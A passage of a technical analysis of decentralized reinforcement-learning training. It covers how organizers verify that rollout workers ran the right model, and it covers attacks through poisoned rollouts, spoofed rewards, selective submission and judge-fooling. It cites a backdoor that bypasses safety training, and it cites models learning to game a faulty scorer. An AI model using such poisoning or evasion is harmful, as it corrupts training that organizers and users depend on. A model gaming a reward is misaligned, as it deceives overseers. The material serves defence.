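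In experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. For each of the rest, the method measures how far the token's score fell below the highest score, and it averages the result over many tokens. It detected 4-bit versions of a model within 300 tokens, but subtler changes took thousands. It checks the output tokens themselves, so the worker doesn't have to send any extra data.

A worker running a compressed model can fool simpler probability checks by adjusting the temperature until its tokens have the right average probability. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, a detector based on that average did little better than chance, but the seed-based check, Token-DiFR, still worked.

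To use this method, the organizer of a volunteer network would have to assign the seeds, because otherwise a worker could try several and keep the rollout it preferred. Workers would also have to use a known sampling procedure, and Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested the method with speculative decoding. For one model, two inference programs, both run honestly, differed about as much as an honest worker differs from one using an 8-bit record of earlier tokens. An organizer that lets contributors run any software they like has to tolerate differences of that size, even when cheating causes them.

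Prime Intellect added reproducible sampling of this kind to the second version of TOPLOC, which it used in SYNTHETIC-2, a later project in which outside machines generated reasoning data. It split some models in that project across several workers, each running some of the layers. If the last worker's output passed, the validator accepted the whole group's work. If it failed, the validator replayed the stages one by one to find the first faulty worker and penalize it.

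### When cheating pays

Validators don't need to check every rollout if workers can't tell which ones they will check. Suppose that cheating saves a worker *s* per batch, the organizer audits each batch with probability *q*, and a worker caught cheating loses *P*. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$qP > s$$

For example, if cheating saves $0.60 on a batch and the organizer audits 5% of batches, the penalty has to be more than $12. If an audit catches only half of the cheating it examines, the penalty has to be more than $24. Very large penalties can also hurt honest workers, who risk losing *P* whenever a check gives a false alarm. This is another reason to reserve automatic bans for tests as reliable as the grail proof.

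The penalty can't exceed what the worker stands to lose. grail's two-hour ban costs a worker 20 six-minute rounds of income, but only if it can't return under another name. If a new identity costs $2 and the old one has no unpaid earnings, *P* is only $2, and the organizer would have to audit more than 30% of batches to deter the same $0.60 saving. The organizer can instead require a deposit or hold back payment until a worker has a long clean record. Both make an identity expensive to abandon, but they also make it harder for honest newcomers to join. grail gives more weight to workers with a consistent history, so a banned worker that starts again loses any extra weight it had earned.

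The number of audits needed depends on how often a worker cheats, not on the size of the network. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, gives the chance of catching at least one false record in *k* audits as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the share of records that are false. Assuming that an audit always recognizes a false rollout, the numbers are:

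| Share of rollouts faked | Audits for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Cheaters are also harder to catch when they can easily create new identities. A worker that fakes 1% of its rollouts and changes identity after every 20 audits has only an 18% chance of being caught under each one.

Random audits also deter cheating better than they keep bad data out. If 5% of batches are audited, a worker that cheats every time gets an average of 19 batches through before the first audit. Even checking everything doesn't keep out bad data if the results arrive late. grail's trainer uses rollouts while the validators are still checking them, so a trusted worker that turns dishonest can affect one round of training. Templar Research says this didn't destabilize learning in its experiments. Fines work only on people motivated by money, not on someone willing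 to pay to influence what the model learns.

These checks assume that the validators are honest, which INTELLECT-2 ensured by letting only trusted parties run them. *VeriLLM* (2025) proposes letting outsiders check one another. Workers commit to their activations before they learn which positions the verifiers will examine, so they can't prepare only those positions. A dispute procedure settles disagreements, and the design requires only one honest verifier.

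### Reproducing the computation exactly

Tolerances give cheaters some room, which exact reproduction would remove. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) makes results exactly reproducible across different GPUs by fixing the order of every addition. The client gives the same job to at least two providers and accepts the answer if they agree. If they disagree, a referee compares hashes of their intermediate results to find the first operation where they differ, and reruns only that operation. The client gets the right answer as long as at least one provider is honest. With a fixed random seed, the procedure covers generating a rollout as well as processing a finished one.

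This method takes much more computing than a fingerprint. On A100 GPUs, fixing the order of operations made inference take 58% longer for a 1-billion-parameter model and 98% longer for an 8-billion-parameter model. Because two providers must do the work, the larger model needs about four times the usual computing. The software also supports only the FP32 format and a single GPU. INTELLECT-2's policy would need 128 GB in FP32, more than any GPU in the tests could hold. Arun and colleagues suggest using the system for occasional audits, so that the second provider would add less computing on average, but every worker would still have to run the slower software all the time.

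Cankaya instead leaves the worker's software unchanged. Ordinary inference on NVIDIA GPUs proved repeatable to the last bit, provided that the validator knew everything that affects the order of additions: the exact GPU model, weights and software versions, how the work was divided among GPUs, and how many texts the worker was processing at each step. The content of the other texts made no difference. The only real randomness came from a few routines for compressed models, in which parallel threads add to a total in whatever order they finish.

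Cankaya also built a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. For one attention block of a 4-billion-parameter model reading 4,000 tokens, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. This would let a validator check workers without owning their kind of GPU, though Cankaya expects the imitation to take at least ten times as much computing as the arithmetic alone.

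Exact matching suits a data center under inspection better than a crowd of volunteers. grail encourages workers to rewrite their software for speed, and workers would have to disclose each change to the order of additions so that validators could reproduce it. Prefill and decoding also round differently, so a validator using standard GPU software would have to repeat the decoding step by step instead of using the more efficient parallel pass. In return, an exact match should be good evidence that the policy did the decoding, because a worker that only ran prefill on the text would leave different rounding errors.

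Software that gives the same result no matter how many texts it processes at once would make exact checks simpler, because the worker wouldn't have to record that number. Cankaya cites one version that reduced throughput by about 20%, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the version it built for its V4 model.

### Cryptographic proofs and trusted chips

A cryptographic proof can show that a computation was correct without anyone repeating it, but producing one is still far too slow for language models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving every token of a 2,000-token answer separately would take about 18 days. Proving a single parallel pass over the finished text would be much quicker, but it would show only that the model processed the text, not that it generated it.

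*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) makes such proofs practical by requiring them for only a few random requests. Even if a proof exposes a false answer only 1% of the time, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching a provider that cheats on a tenth of its requests. Across a large service, these audits reduce throughput by about 1%. But the method is meant for customers of companies that keep their weights secret. A decentralized training run sends its weights to every worker, so its validators can run the model themselves.

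Trusted hardware is a more practical alternative. Some recent data-center GPUs can run a program in a protected mode and sign a statement of what they ran. That statement could cover the sampling as well as the model. The organizer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the worker. Guo and colleagues report a slowdown of about 20% on an H100, which is less than the overhead of checking every rollout at the lower prefill speeds. But only certain NVIDIA chips support the feature, so relying on it would exclude the consumer graphics cards that most volunteers own.

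## Poisoned rollouts, false rewards and selective submission

A worker can run the right model and still damage training. In a poisoned rollout, the answer is correct and earns its reward, but the text around it contains something an attacker wants the policy to learn. In reward spoofing, the worker reports a score that the rollout didn't earn. In selective submission, every rollout is genuine and correctly scored, but the worker generates more rollouts than it submits and chooses which ones the trainer sees, so the sample is biased.

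A defense against poisoned rollouts, false rewards or selective submission often does nothing against the other two. Recomputing rewards exposes false ones, but it doesn't catch poisoned rollouts, because their reported rewards are already correct. Selective submission is the hardest to detect because each submitted rollout is valid on its own.

### One advantage for every token

GRPO is vulnerable to poisoning because it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. For right-or-wrong rewards, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, use a short formula for its size. If a group has *n*₊ correct rollouts and *n*₋ wrong ones, the advantages are

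$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{n_-}{n_+}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{n_+}{n_-}}$$

The formula uses nothing else about the rollout. Wang and colleagues worried about lucky guesses because they earn as much credit as sound reasoning. An irrelevant sentence inside a correct answer also earns this credit.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, calculated how an attacker's influence depends on its share of a group. Suppose that a fraction *c* of the rollouts are poisoned and correct, and all the others fail. Each poisoned rollout has an advantage of √((1 − *c*)/*c*), so together their push on the policy, averaged over the group, is

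$$c \times \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{c}} = \sqrt{c(1-c)}$$

The poisoned rollouts' total advantage, divided by the group size, is largest when half the group is poisoned, at 0.5. When one fifth is poisoned, it is still 0.4, because each poisoned rollout gets a larger advantage when there are fewer of them.

The attack weakens as more honest rollouts succeed. In a group of 12 with three poisoned rollouts, each poisoned rollout has an advantage of 1.73 if all nine honest ones fail, 1 if three succeed, and 0.30 if eight succeed. Poisoning is therefore most effective on problems that the policy can't yet solve, which are also the most useful problems for reinforcement learning.

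### The "Hail to the Thief" experiments

Blagoev and colleagues, from the decentralized-training company Gensyn and the University of Neuchâtel, tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters. Four nodes each trained their own copy of the model on shared rollouts. One node was malicious and supplied a quarter of the rollouts. Each update used 32 prompts with 12 rollouts per prompt, and the team ran every experiment five times.

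Of the four attacks tested, one taught the honest models an irrelevant phrase, one a false equation (2 + 2 = 5), one a habit of importing the attacker's code library, and one a habit of writing needlessly long answers.

| Attack | Result in honest models | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant phrase | In almost 100% of rollouts within 40 updates | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| False equation | About 90% success | Didn't stop it | Models unlearned it after about 50 updates |
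| Code library | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Longer answers | Length more than doubled | Didn't stop it | Didn't stop it |

The code attack was the least successful, partly because many programs did not need the functions in the attacker's library. On a model with 3 billion parameters, most of the attacks took longer to work, but the length attack was more effective.

An attacker gains a lot from choosing its own prompts. Blagoev and colleagues compared two arrangements. In the "vertical" one, each node picks its prompts and writes the whole group of rollouts for each. In the "horizontal" one, all nodes contribute rollouts to the same prompts. The false equation worked only in the vertical arrangement, because the attacker needed problems whose solutions naturally involve adding or multiplying 2 and 2. That attack also weakened only slightly when the attacker's share of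 the network fell. In the horizontal arrangement, the phrase attack failed when the attacker's share was very low, because honest rollouts made up most of every group.

INTELLECT-2 falls between the two arrangements. Workers couldn't choose their prompts, but they reported advantages as well as rewards, which suggests that each worker generated whole groups of rollouts. Splitting each group among several workers would limit how much any one worker could manipulate it, but the trainer would have to wait for the slowest worker in each group.

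Keeping the answers secret doesn't stop these attacks. In another test, the attacker had no answer key, so it generated several solutions to each problem and assumed the most common answer was right. The phrase and length attacks worked about as well as before. A penalty for drifting from the original model, which GRPO can include, gave little protection and slowed honest learning.

These attacks would probably take longer in a real run, because Blagoev and colleagues used a high learning rate. Their rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ is 20 times the rate in grail's tests with 7-billion-parameter models and 67 times INTELLECT-2's. They report that an attacker could poison more than 60% of honest models' rollouts within 20 updates. If the effect is proportional to the learning rate, which is only a rough assumption, the same result would take 400 updates on grail. Grail makes at most eight updates per six-minute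 round, so the attack would take at least five hours, and a patient attacker could easily wait that long.

An organizer also can't rely on a drop in performance to reveal poisoning. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes a hidden trigger that bypasses a model's safety training. Planting it took about 200 poisoned samples and had almost no effect on how well the model learned its tasks. This suggests that a normal reward curve doesn't rule out poisoning. However, the attack went through the training dataset, which the organizer of a decentralized run normally controls, so it isn't evidence that rollout workers could do the same.

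### Token checks and judge models

Blagoev and colleagues' token check accepts a rollout only if every token is among the current model's 50 most likely tokens at that position. The check needs one parallel pass over the text. Honest workers must also sample only from those 50 tokens, because otherwise they would sometimes fail by chance.

This check caught the phrase and the code library, which the model would almost never have written. It missed most of the false equations because a small model assigns "5" a low but not negligible probability after "2 + 2 =". Gensyn's *Hail to the Thief*, a blog summary of the work, puts the detection rate for false equations at roughly 20%.

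grail's probability test would probably be worse at catching short insertions, because six strange tokens in a rollout of 1,000 barely change the 10th percentile. Its separate test of the opening might catch a phrase there but not one further on. Detecting an insertion requires attention to the worst few tokens.

Fixing the random seed would be a stronger defense. If the policy writes "4" under the assigned seed, a worker that submits "5" cannot attribute the difference to random sampling, even though another seed could have produced "5". Karvonen and colleagues describe versions of their seed-based score that give extra weight to rare, large deviations. These would be better suited to detecting a single false equation than an average over the rollout.

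The other defense was a judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that read each rollout and wrote a critique before accepting or rejecting it. Rejected rollouts got a reward of zero. In a separate test, the judge accepted 1.5% of rollouts with false equations and 3.8% of those with the phrase, but only 75% of good honest solutions.

Suppose a network produces 100 correct rollouts, 25 of them poisoned with the phrase. At those rates, the judge would accept about one poisoned rollout and 56 honest ones. The poisoned share of rewarded rollouts would fall from 25% to under 2%, but the other 19 honest rollouts would receive zero reward.

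The judge's accuracy depended heavily on its instructions, not only on its size. When it didn't write a critique, it accepted 86% of rollouts containing the phrase. A 32-billion-parameter judge that wrote critiques accepted 37%, apparently because it concentrated on the mathematics and ignored the irrelevant text. The sources also disagree about code. Blagoev and colleagues report that the judge completely prevented the code attack, while Gensyn says the team didn't manage to use the judge on code.

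Using a judge adds a lot of computing when the policy is small. Reading a token with a 14-billion-parameter judge takes over nine times as much computing as generating one with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and the judge also has to generate its critique. For a policy the size of INTELLECT-2, reading would take less than half as much computing per token as generating. When the policy judged the rollouts itself, it ended up accepting everything, because training rewarded it for correct answers and never for detecting poisoned rollouts.

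None of the attackers in these experiments tried to evade the defenses. That matters most for the language-model judge, since language models are easy to fool. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that one 72-billion-parameter judge approved meaningless answers, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, about 67% of the time on average.

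### Who computes the reward

In INTELLECT-2, workers scored their own rollouts, and validators checked only that the reported rewards and advantages were within preset bounds. Jaghouar and colleagues describe this as a check that the values are reasonable. This check would catch a reward of 1,000 or an advantage above 3.87 (the highest possible in a group of 16 rollouts), but not a worker that reported a reward of 1 for a wrong answer.

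On grail, validators recompute the reward for the rollouts they sample and compare it with the worker's figure. For math and short programs, this is a much better design. Comparing a final answer with an answer key takes almost no computing, and the validator already has the text because the inference proof requires it. The trainer can also calculate the advantages from the rewards itself, so it doesn't need to trust the workers for those.

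Recomputation requires both sides to run the same scoring program with the same settings. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common math checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically equivalent to the reference. Two configurations of one software library disagreed on half of these answers. A network that let workers choose their own settings would ban honest workers over differences in answer format, such as a fraction instead of a decimal.

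A matching score also doesn't prove that the answer is right, because the validator runs the same imperfect program. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker was run on a sample of software-repair tasks. For 28.5% of them, it found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. A worker that submitted such a patch would pass recomputation every time.

### How much damage false rewards do

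Training can tolerate a surprising number of wrong rewards if they are random. Gupta and Joshi describe a simple model in which the learning signal shrinks by a factor

$$J = 1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-$$

where *ρ*₊ is the chance that a wrong rollout is scored as correct and *ρ*₋ the chance that a correct one is scored as wrong. If a quarter of the workers assign rewards by coin flip, each chance is 12.5% and *J* is 0.75. If those workers reverse every reward instead, *J* is 0.5. On this model, learning goes backward only if more than half of the workers report reversed rewards.

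Experiments partly support this. When researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72% on a math test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although *J* was still 0.4. The damage also depends on how the errors are distributed. In one study, reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups left the model's best result within 2 points of normal, while reversing 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by 3 to 4.7 points. Splitting groups among workers, which helps against poisoning, would therefore make unchecked spoofing worse, because a few dishonest workers could affect many more groups.

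A scorer that consistently rewards the wrong thing does more damage than one that makes random errors. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters on grade-school math. With 10% of rewards flipped at random, the two runs achieved 91% and 106% of the normal improvement. When the reward measured only the answer's format, they achieved 30% and 16%.

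In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied consistent errors under more controlled conditions. They trained models on decimal arithmetic with a scoring program that also gave full marks to any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly correct working and stopped improving early. When it was "python", the model learned to write imitation code with an arbitrary number as its output. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with correct scoring. The error rate at the start of training didn't predict the outcome, because an error that is rare at first becomes common once the model learns to trigger it.

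These results suggest that workers spoofing rewards to save money are mostly a nuisance. If a worker gives every rollout in a group a 1, the group provides no training signal and the trainer discards it. If the worker assigns ones and zeros at random, it adds noise. A worker that consistently rewards a chosen behavior is more dangerous, but Egashira and colleagues changed the scoring program for every rollout, whereas a few dishonest workers would control only some of the scores. Training on honestly scored groups would discourage a behavior that led to wrong answers, but would do much less to discourage a harmless-looking habit, since rollouts that showed it could still be correct.

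### Rewards for tasks with tools

Recomputing a reward is much harder when the policy has used tools. To score a software task, the validator has to rebuild the environment the policy worked in, with the right files and programs, before it can run the tests. Those environments are often faulty. *Train What You Deploy* (2026), which describes training a coding agent, reports that a check before training marked 6.9% of 14,601 environments invalid, mostly because they failed a test of their own starting state. If a validator's score differed from the worker's, the validator would have to work out whether the worker had lied or the environment had broken.

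A rollout also includes the results of tool calls, which the policy doesn't write. An inference proof confirms what the policy computed after reading those results, but not that the results are real. A worker could skip a slow test run and insert a line saying that everything passed. To detect this, the validator has to repeat the commands in order. Reading the text in one parallel pass doesn't shorten this check, because ten minutes of commands still take about ten minutes to run.

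Some tasks can't be repeated. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, mentions a system that bases its rewards on the live web, where a page may change before a validator visits it. The survey also notes that developers who release research agents seldom publish a version of the reward that others can rerun.

The organizer could avoid much of this by hosting the tools itself. Workers would generate the text and send each command to a trusted sandbox, so the tool results and the final score would both come from the organizer's machines. The organizer could also keep the tests hidden until the rollout was finished, which is impossible if the worker's owner has to run them. However, each tool call would take longer, and the organizer would have to spend a lot on CPUs, as the size of Reflection's sandbox fleet indicates.

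Central sandboxes would also protect contributors. INTELLECT-2 ran policy-written code in sandboxes on contributors' machines. Jaghouar and colleagues considered this safe enough for simple programming puzzles, but said tasks with file system access would need stronger isolation.

### Choosing which rollouts to submit

Suppose the policy solves a problem one time in eight. An honest group of eight rollouts contains one correct rollout on average. When it contains exactly one, that rollout has an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, and each wrong one has about −0.38. A worker could instead generate about 32 rollouts, which would contain four correct ones on average, and submit those four with four of the failures. Each correct rollout would then have an advantage of 1.0 and each wrong one −1.0. The problem would appear to have a 50% success rate, so an organizer that chooses problems by difficulty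 might drop it too soon.

The advantages of the correct rollouts add up to 4 in the selected group and 2.65 in the honest one, so the selected group's update is about 1.5 times as large. This fits the finding of *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) that a group provides the strongest signal when half its rollouts succeed. If the worker selected only by whether the answer was right, its correct rollouts are still typical of the policy's correct rollouts, and its failures are typical failures. On average, the update then points in the same direction as an honest one but is larger, which gives some problems too much weight.

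Selecting rollouts by any other property changes what the policy learns. In the length attack in "Hail to the Thief", the attacker had the model being trained write 80 answers to each question and submitted the longest correct one. That answer passed the token check because the right model had written every token, and it passed the judge because the reasoning was sound.

Some countermeasures that could replace the token check are simple but narrow. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit suited to the task. INTELLECT-2's length penalty would also have helped, since it reduced the reward by 0.3 for every 1,000 tokens by which a rollout missed its target length. But an attacker could instead select for tone, opinion or coding style, which a length penalty does not affect.

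Assigning prompts by seed doesn't prevent selective submission either. In INTELLECT-2, validators could recalculate the seeds, which stopped workers from picking easy problems or reusing ones they had already solved. But workers could still choose which completions to submit, because random sampling can produce any number of valid rollouts from the same prompt. Within a step, the seed changed only when a worker submitted a file, so a worker could discard a group of rollouts and try the same prompts again.

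Assigning the sampling seed as well as the prompt would close most of this gap. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a worker could deliberately choose the second and get a different continuation that still passes verification. Only exactly reproducible arithmetic would prevent this.

The organizer could use less computation by looking at a worker's record over many rollouts. Blagoev and colleagues say that it is practically impossible to tell a malicious long answer from an honest one. They are right about a single answer but too pessimistic about a series. The organizer could generate a few rollouts for the same prompts and compare the lengths. An honest worker's correct answer is longer than the policy's median correct answer about half the time, so the chance that 20 in a row are longer is about one in a million. Generating the comparison rollouts takes more computation than an ordinary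 check, but the organizer needs only a small sample per worker. The main weakness is that the organizer has to know which property to measure.

### What payment rules encourage

Selective submission takes a lot of compute when an attacker generates 80 answers to submit one. But some payment rules make it profitable even for workers who don't care what the policy learns.

grail pays according to the number of valid rollouts, however long they are. Suppose half of a policy's rollouts take 1,000 tokens and half take 9,000. An honest worker generates 5,000 tokens per rollout on average. A worker that abandons every rollout that reaches 1,000 tokens without finishing needs two attempts on average, or 2,000 tokens, for each one it submits. It can hand in 2.5 times as many rollouts with the same hardware, and all of them are genuine. The trainer, however, never sees the policy's long reasoning.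 Paying per token would remove this incentive, but it would make padding profitable. Templar Research acknowledges that rewarding throughput can encourage overly aggressive sampling and harm training.

The number of identities a worker uses also depends on the payment rule. If payment is proportional to output, a worker can split one machine's work among several identities without losing pay, and a cheater who does this has spare accounts to use after a ban. A network can discourage splitting by making payment grow faster than output.

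For example, suppose two workers each produce 10 rollouts and share $100 in proportion to the square of their output. Each scores 100 and gets $50. If one of them splits into two identities with five rollouts each, its combined score falls to 25 + 25 = 50 out of 150, and its share falls to $33. With the fourth power, which grail uses, its share would fall to $11.

The square rule also pays small contributors less per rollout. Two strangers with five rollouts each would get about $17 apiece, but $25 apiece if they merged. On grail, the most productive worker submitted about 55 times as many rollouts as a single GPU running the default software, which gave it about 9 million times the score. Such a rule is meant to stop one operator from posing as many, but it also pushes the network toward a few large operators. That makes poisoning more dangerous, because the attacker's share of the rollouts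 largely determines whether the attack works.

On grail, a worker's payment weight also determines whether the trainer trusts its rollouts, so even an attacker with no interest in money must first build a record of honest work. This makes an attack harder but can't rule one out.

### Training before validation ends

INTELLECT-2's trainer read only files that the validators had accepted. If a file failed, the worker lost its stake and its place in the network. The validators examined only a sample of each submission, so the checks typically took less than a minute and added little to a step of about 22 minutes.

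grail checks rollouts in the round after workers write them, while the trainer is already using them. Waiting for the results would make every rollout one round older. Templar Research argues that a dishonest worker can affect only a single round before the validators catch it.

That exposure is small if the checks can detect the attack. One round contains at most eight updates, and at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ these add up to less than half of one update in the "Hail to the Thief" experiments. However, *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* describes a later version of grail that stores rollouts from several rounds and draws on them repeatedly. If the system trains on them before validation ends, it also has to delete a worker's stored rollouts when a check fails, or it will keep training on the bad data after banning the worker.

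## What hardware can serve as a rollout worker

A worker can generate rollouts only if its GPUs can hold the whole policy in memory. Generating takes much less memory than training, but a 32-billion-parameter model is too large for any single consumer GPU unless the worker compresses it. The largest open-weight models are too large for most data-center machines.

### The memory a worker needs

The GPUs have to hold the weights, some working space for intermediate results, and a record of the tokens in every unfinished rollout. This record, the key-value cache (KV cache), saves the model from reprocessing the whole text each time it writes a token. Its size per token, in bytes, is

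$$2 \times L \times H \times d \times b$$

where *L* is the number of layers, *H* the number of key-value heads in each layer, *d* the size of a head and *b* the number of bytes per value. The 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value.

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model with 64 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128. In BF16, each token takes 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes in the key-value cache. A rollout at the run's limit of 32K tokens therefore needs 8.6 GB of cache, on top of about 64 GB for the weights.

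The table leaves 10% of memory as working space, the same share that Reflection left when it served Beam.

| Machine | Memory | Left for the cache | Rollouts of 32K tokens | Rollouts of 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 3090 | 24 GB | Weights don't fit | None | None |
| One RTX 5090 | 32 GB | Weights don't fit | None | None |
| One H100 | 80 GB | 8 GB | About 1 | About 4 |
| Four RTX 3090s | 96 GB | 22 GB | 2 or 3 | About 11 |
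| Four RTX 5090s | 128 GB | 51 GB | About 6 | About 24 |
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | 512 GB | About 60 | About 244 |

Training with Adam takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the BF16 weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the FP32 copy and 8 for Adam's two running averages. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that is 512 GB before any working space, eight times as much as the weights alone. Similarly, the *Beam Model Technical Report* puts a full checkpoint during pretraining at 7.7 TB, or about 15 bytes per parameter.

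### Did INTELLECT-2 run on consumer GPUs?

Jaghouar and colleagues say that INTELLECT-2's workers "can run on consumer-grade GPUs", and in the launch post they give the example of a machine with four RTX 3090s. The table supports this, since such a machine has enough memory for the weights and two or three full-length rollouts. But few people own a computer with four high-end gaming cards, and a computer with only one could not have taken part.

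There is less evidence about what hardware contributors used. Jaghouar and colleagues mention "full H100 nodes", which finished their batches sooner than other machines, but they don't report how much of the work consumer cards did. The run shows that strangers will contribute GPUs, but it isn't good evidence that gaming computers can supply most of the rollouts.

The launch post also describes giving weaker machines prompts with shorter target lengths. A 2,000-token rollout needs about 0.5 GB of cache, so four RTX 3090s could generate about 40 at once. This works only if the policy keeps to its target length, and Jaghouar and colleagues report that it didn't learn to do so strictly.

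### Why small cards are also slow

A shortage of memory also reduces speed, because fewer rollouts can share each reading of the weights. The worker also has to read every rollout's cache. If *W* is the size of the weights, *C* the cache for one rollout, *n* the number of rollouts in progress and *B* the memory bandwidth, the worker produces at most

$$\frac{nB}{W + nC}$$

tokens per second.

Four RTX 3090s can together read about 3,700 GB a second from memory, and eight H100s about 26,800 GB, or seven times as much. When each machine runs as many 8,000-token rollouts as it can hold, the formula gives about 470 tokens a second for the 3090s and 11,400 for the H100s, or 24 times as many. The H100s' advantage in tokens is larger than their advantage in memory speed because they share each reading of the weights among 244 rollouts instead of 11.

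At those speeds, producing INTELLECT-2's 4,096 training rollouts in 22 minutes would take about 53 of the four-card machines or three H100 servers. Real speeds are lower, particularly on the 3090s, because the cards must exchange intermediate results at every layer and the links between cards are slower in consumer machines.

*RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the same effect when it balances work between GPUs. If a GPU has only a few rollouts in progress, moving some to another machine reduces the first GPU's output without speeding up the rollouts that remain.

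### Mixture-of-experts models

A worker running a mixture-of-experts model has to hold all the experts, because each token may need different ones. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters for each token. It does less arithmetic per token than INTELLECT-2's policy but needs almost 16 times as much memory for its weights, about 1 TB in BF16.

Prime Intellect's later model, described in *INTELLECT-3* by Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, has the same problem on a smaller scale. It has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active. The next table shows how many cards are needed to hold the weights alone, again leaving 10% of memory free.

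| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights in BF16 | 24 GB cards | 80 GB cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | 32 billion | 64 GB | 3 | 1 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 106 billion | 12 billion | 212 GB | 10 | 3 |
| Beam | 501 billion | 23 billion | 1 TB | 47 | 14 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 5.6 TB | 260 | 78 |

A machine that barely holds the weights is also a poor rollout worker, because it has little memory left for cache. When Reflection served Beam in BF16 on four B300s, each with more than three times the memory of an H100, the weights left room for only 213,000 tokens of cache. Eight B300s had room for 11.7 million, 55 times as many.

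Small batches are less efficient in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones. A single rollout reads only the active parameters at each step, but each rollout added to a small batch tends to use different experts, so the worker has to read more of the model. Rollouts share these reads efficiently only when the batch is large enough to use most of the experts.

### Running a compressed policy

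Quantization can make a model fit on smaller cards. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, takes 4.5 bits per weight including scaling factors, so a 32-billion-parameter model would need about 18 GB. A 24 GB card could then hold the model and about 14,000 tokens of cache, enough for one 8,000-token rollout but not for a full-length one. A 32 GB card would have room for about 41,000 tokens, or five 8,000-token rollouts.

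For Beam, Reflection compressed only the experts, which reduced the weights from 934 GiB to about 274 GiB. Four GPUs running the compressed version produced six times as many tokens per GPU as eight running the BF16 version, at the same speed per user. The compressed version scored an average of 0.45 points lower on 22 benchmarks.

But the two versions are slightly different policies, even though they score almost the same. Given identical text, they agreed on the most probable next token 96.8% of the time, so their first choices would differ at about 250 positions in an 8,000-token rollout. This is a form of training-inference mismatch, and Marek and Ryabinin's experiments suggest that training can tolerate it if the rounding is mild.

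A worker can't switch to a compressed model on its own, because a validator running the BF16 policy may reject its inference proofs. The organizer would have to make the compressed model the official rollout policy, broadcast it after every step and give the validators the same version.

Compressing the model at every step is feasible if it is quick. Reflection's calibration for NVFP4 took about six hours on eight GPUs, far too long to repeat at every step. But simple rounding without calibration was nearly as accurate, with 96.7% agreement. Reflection's 8-bit version used only simple rounding and halved the memory.

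### Splitting the model or training a smaller one

Jaghouar and colleagues suggest splitting large models across several consumer machines. Each machine holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next. A 32-billion-parameter model needs little bandwidth for this, since each machine sends only about 10 KB per token. The problem is delay, because a token has to go through every machine before the model can start on the next one.

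Suppose four machines, each with one RTX 3090, split the model between them, and a message from one to another takes 50 milliseconds. Each token then takes 0.2 seconds of network time, plus about 0.07 seconds for the cards to read their weights. An 8,000-token rollout would take about 36 minutes, longer than one of INTELLECT-2's steps. With 11 rollouts in progress, the group would produce about 40 tokens a second, compared with 470 if the four cards were in one machine. If one machine left, the group would lose part of the cache for every rollout.

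Beam would need 47 such machines. Network delay alone would add more than two seconds per token, so an 8,000-token rollout would take over five hours. Prime Intellect split models across workers in SYNTHETIC-2, but the aim there was to collect data, and slow generation matters less for that than when a trainer is waiting for fresh rollouts.

The simplest solution is to train a smaller model. An 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB in BF16, which leaves room on a 24 GB card for about four 8,000-token rollouts. The ECHO-2 experiments used models of this size on RTX 5090s, so they are better evidence than INTELLECT-2 that consumer cards can serve as rollout workers. Some projects train models small enough for laptops.

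The fifth premise therefore holds for models of up to about 10 billion parameters on single consumer cards, and up to about 30 billion on machines with several. Larger models require participants who own data-center servers. Each participant in Covenant-72B was expected to provide eight B200s, and a machine of that size could hold Beam. An open network can attract owners of such servers, but there are far fewer of them than owners of consumer cards.

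### Idle and preemptible GPUs

Data-center GPUs are easier to get as spare capacity, which cloud companies sell at a discount on the condition that they can take it back at any time. According to *AuroraRL*, one of these preemptible machines typically stays available for only a few hours. Losing a machine is a serious problem for a trainer, whose GPUs all depend on one another, but much less so for rollout workers, which run independently.

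RLBoost combines a trainer on reserved hardware with preemptible workers that have two H100s each. Workers send back each token as they generate it. If a worker is lost, another processes the partial rollout in a single parallel pass and continues it. In a test where three of six workers were lost 200 seconds into a step, continuing the partial rollouts caused 76% less delay than restarting them. Reflection's system instead restarts interrupted rollouts from the prompt.

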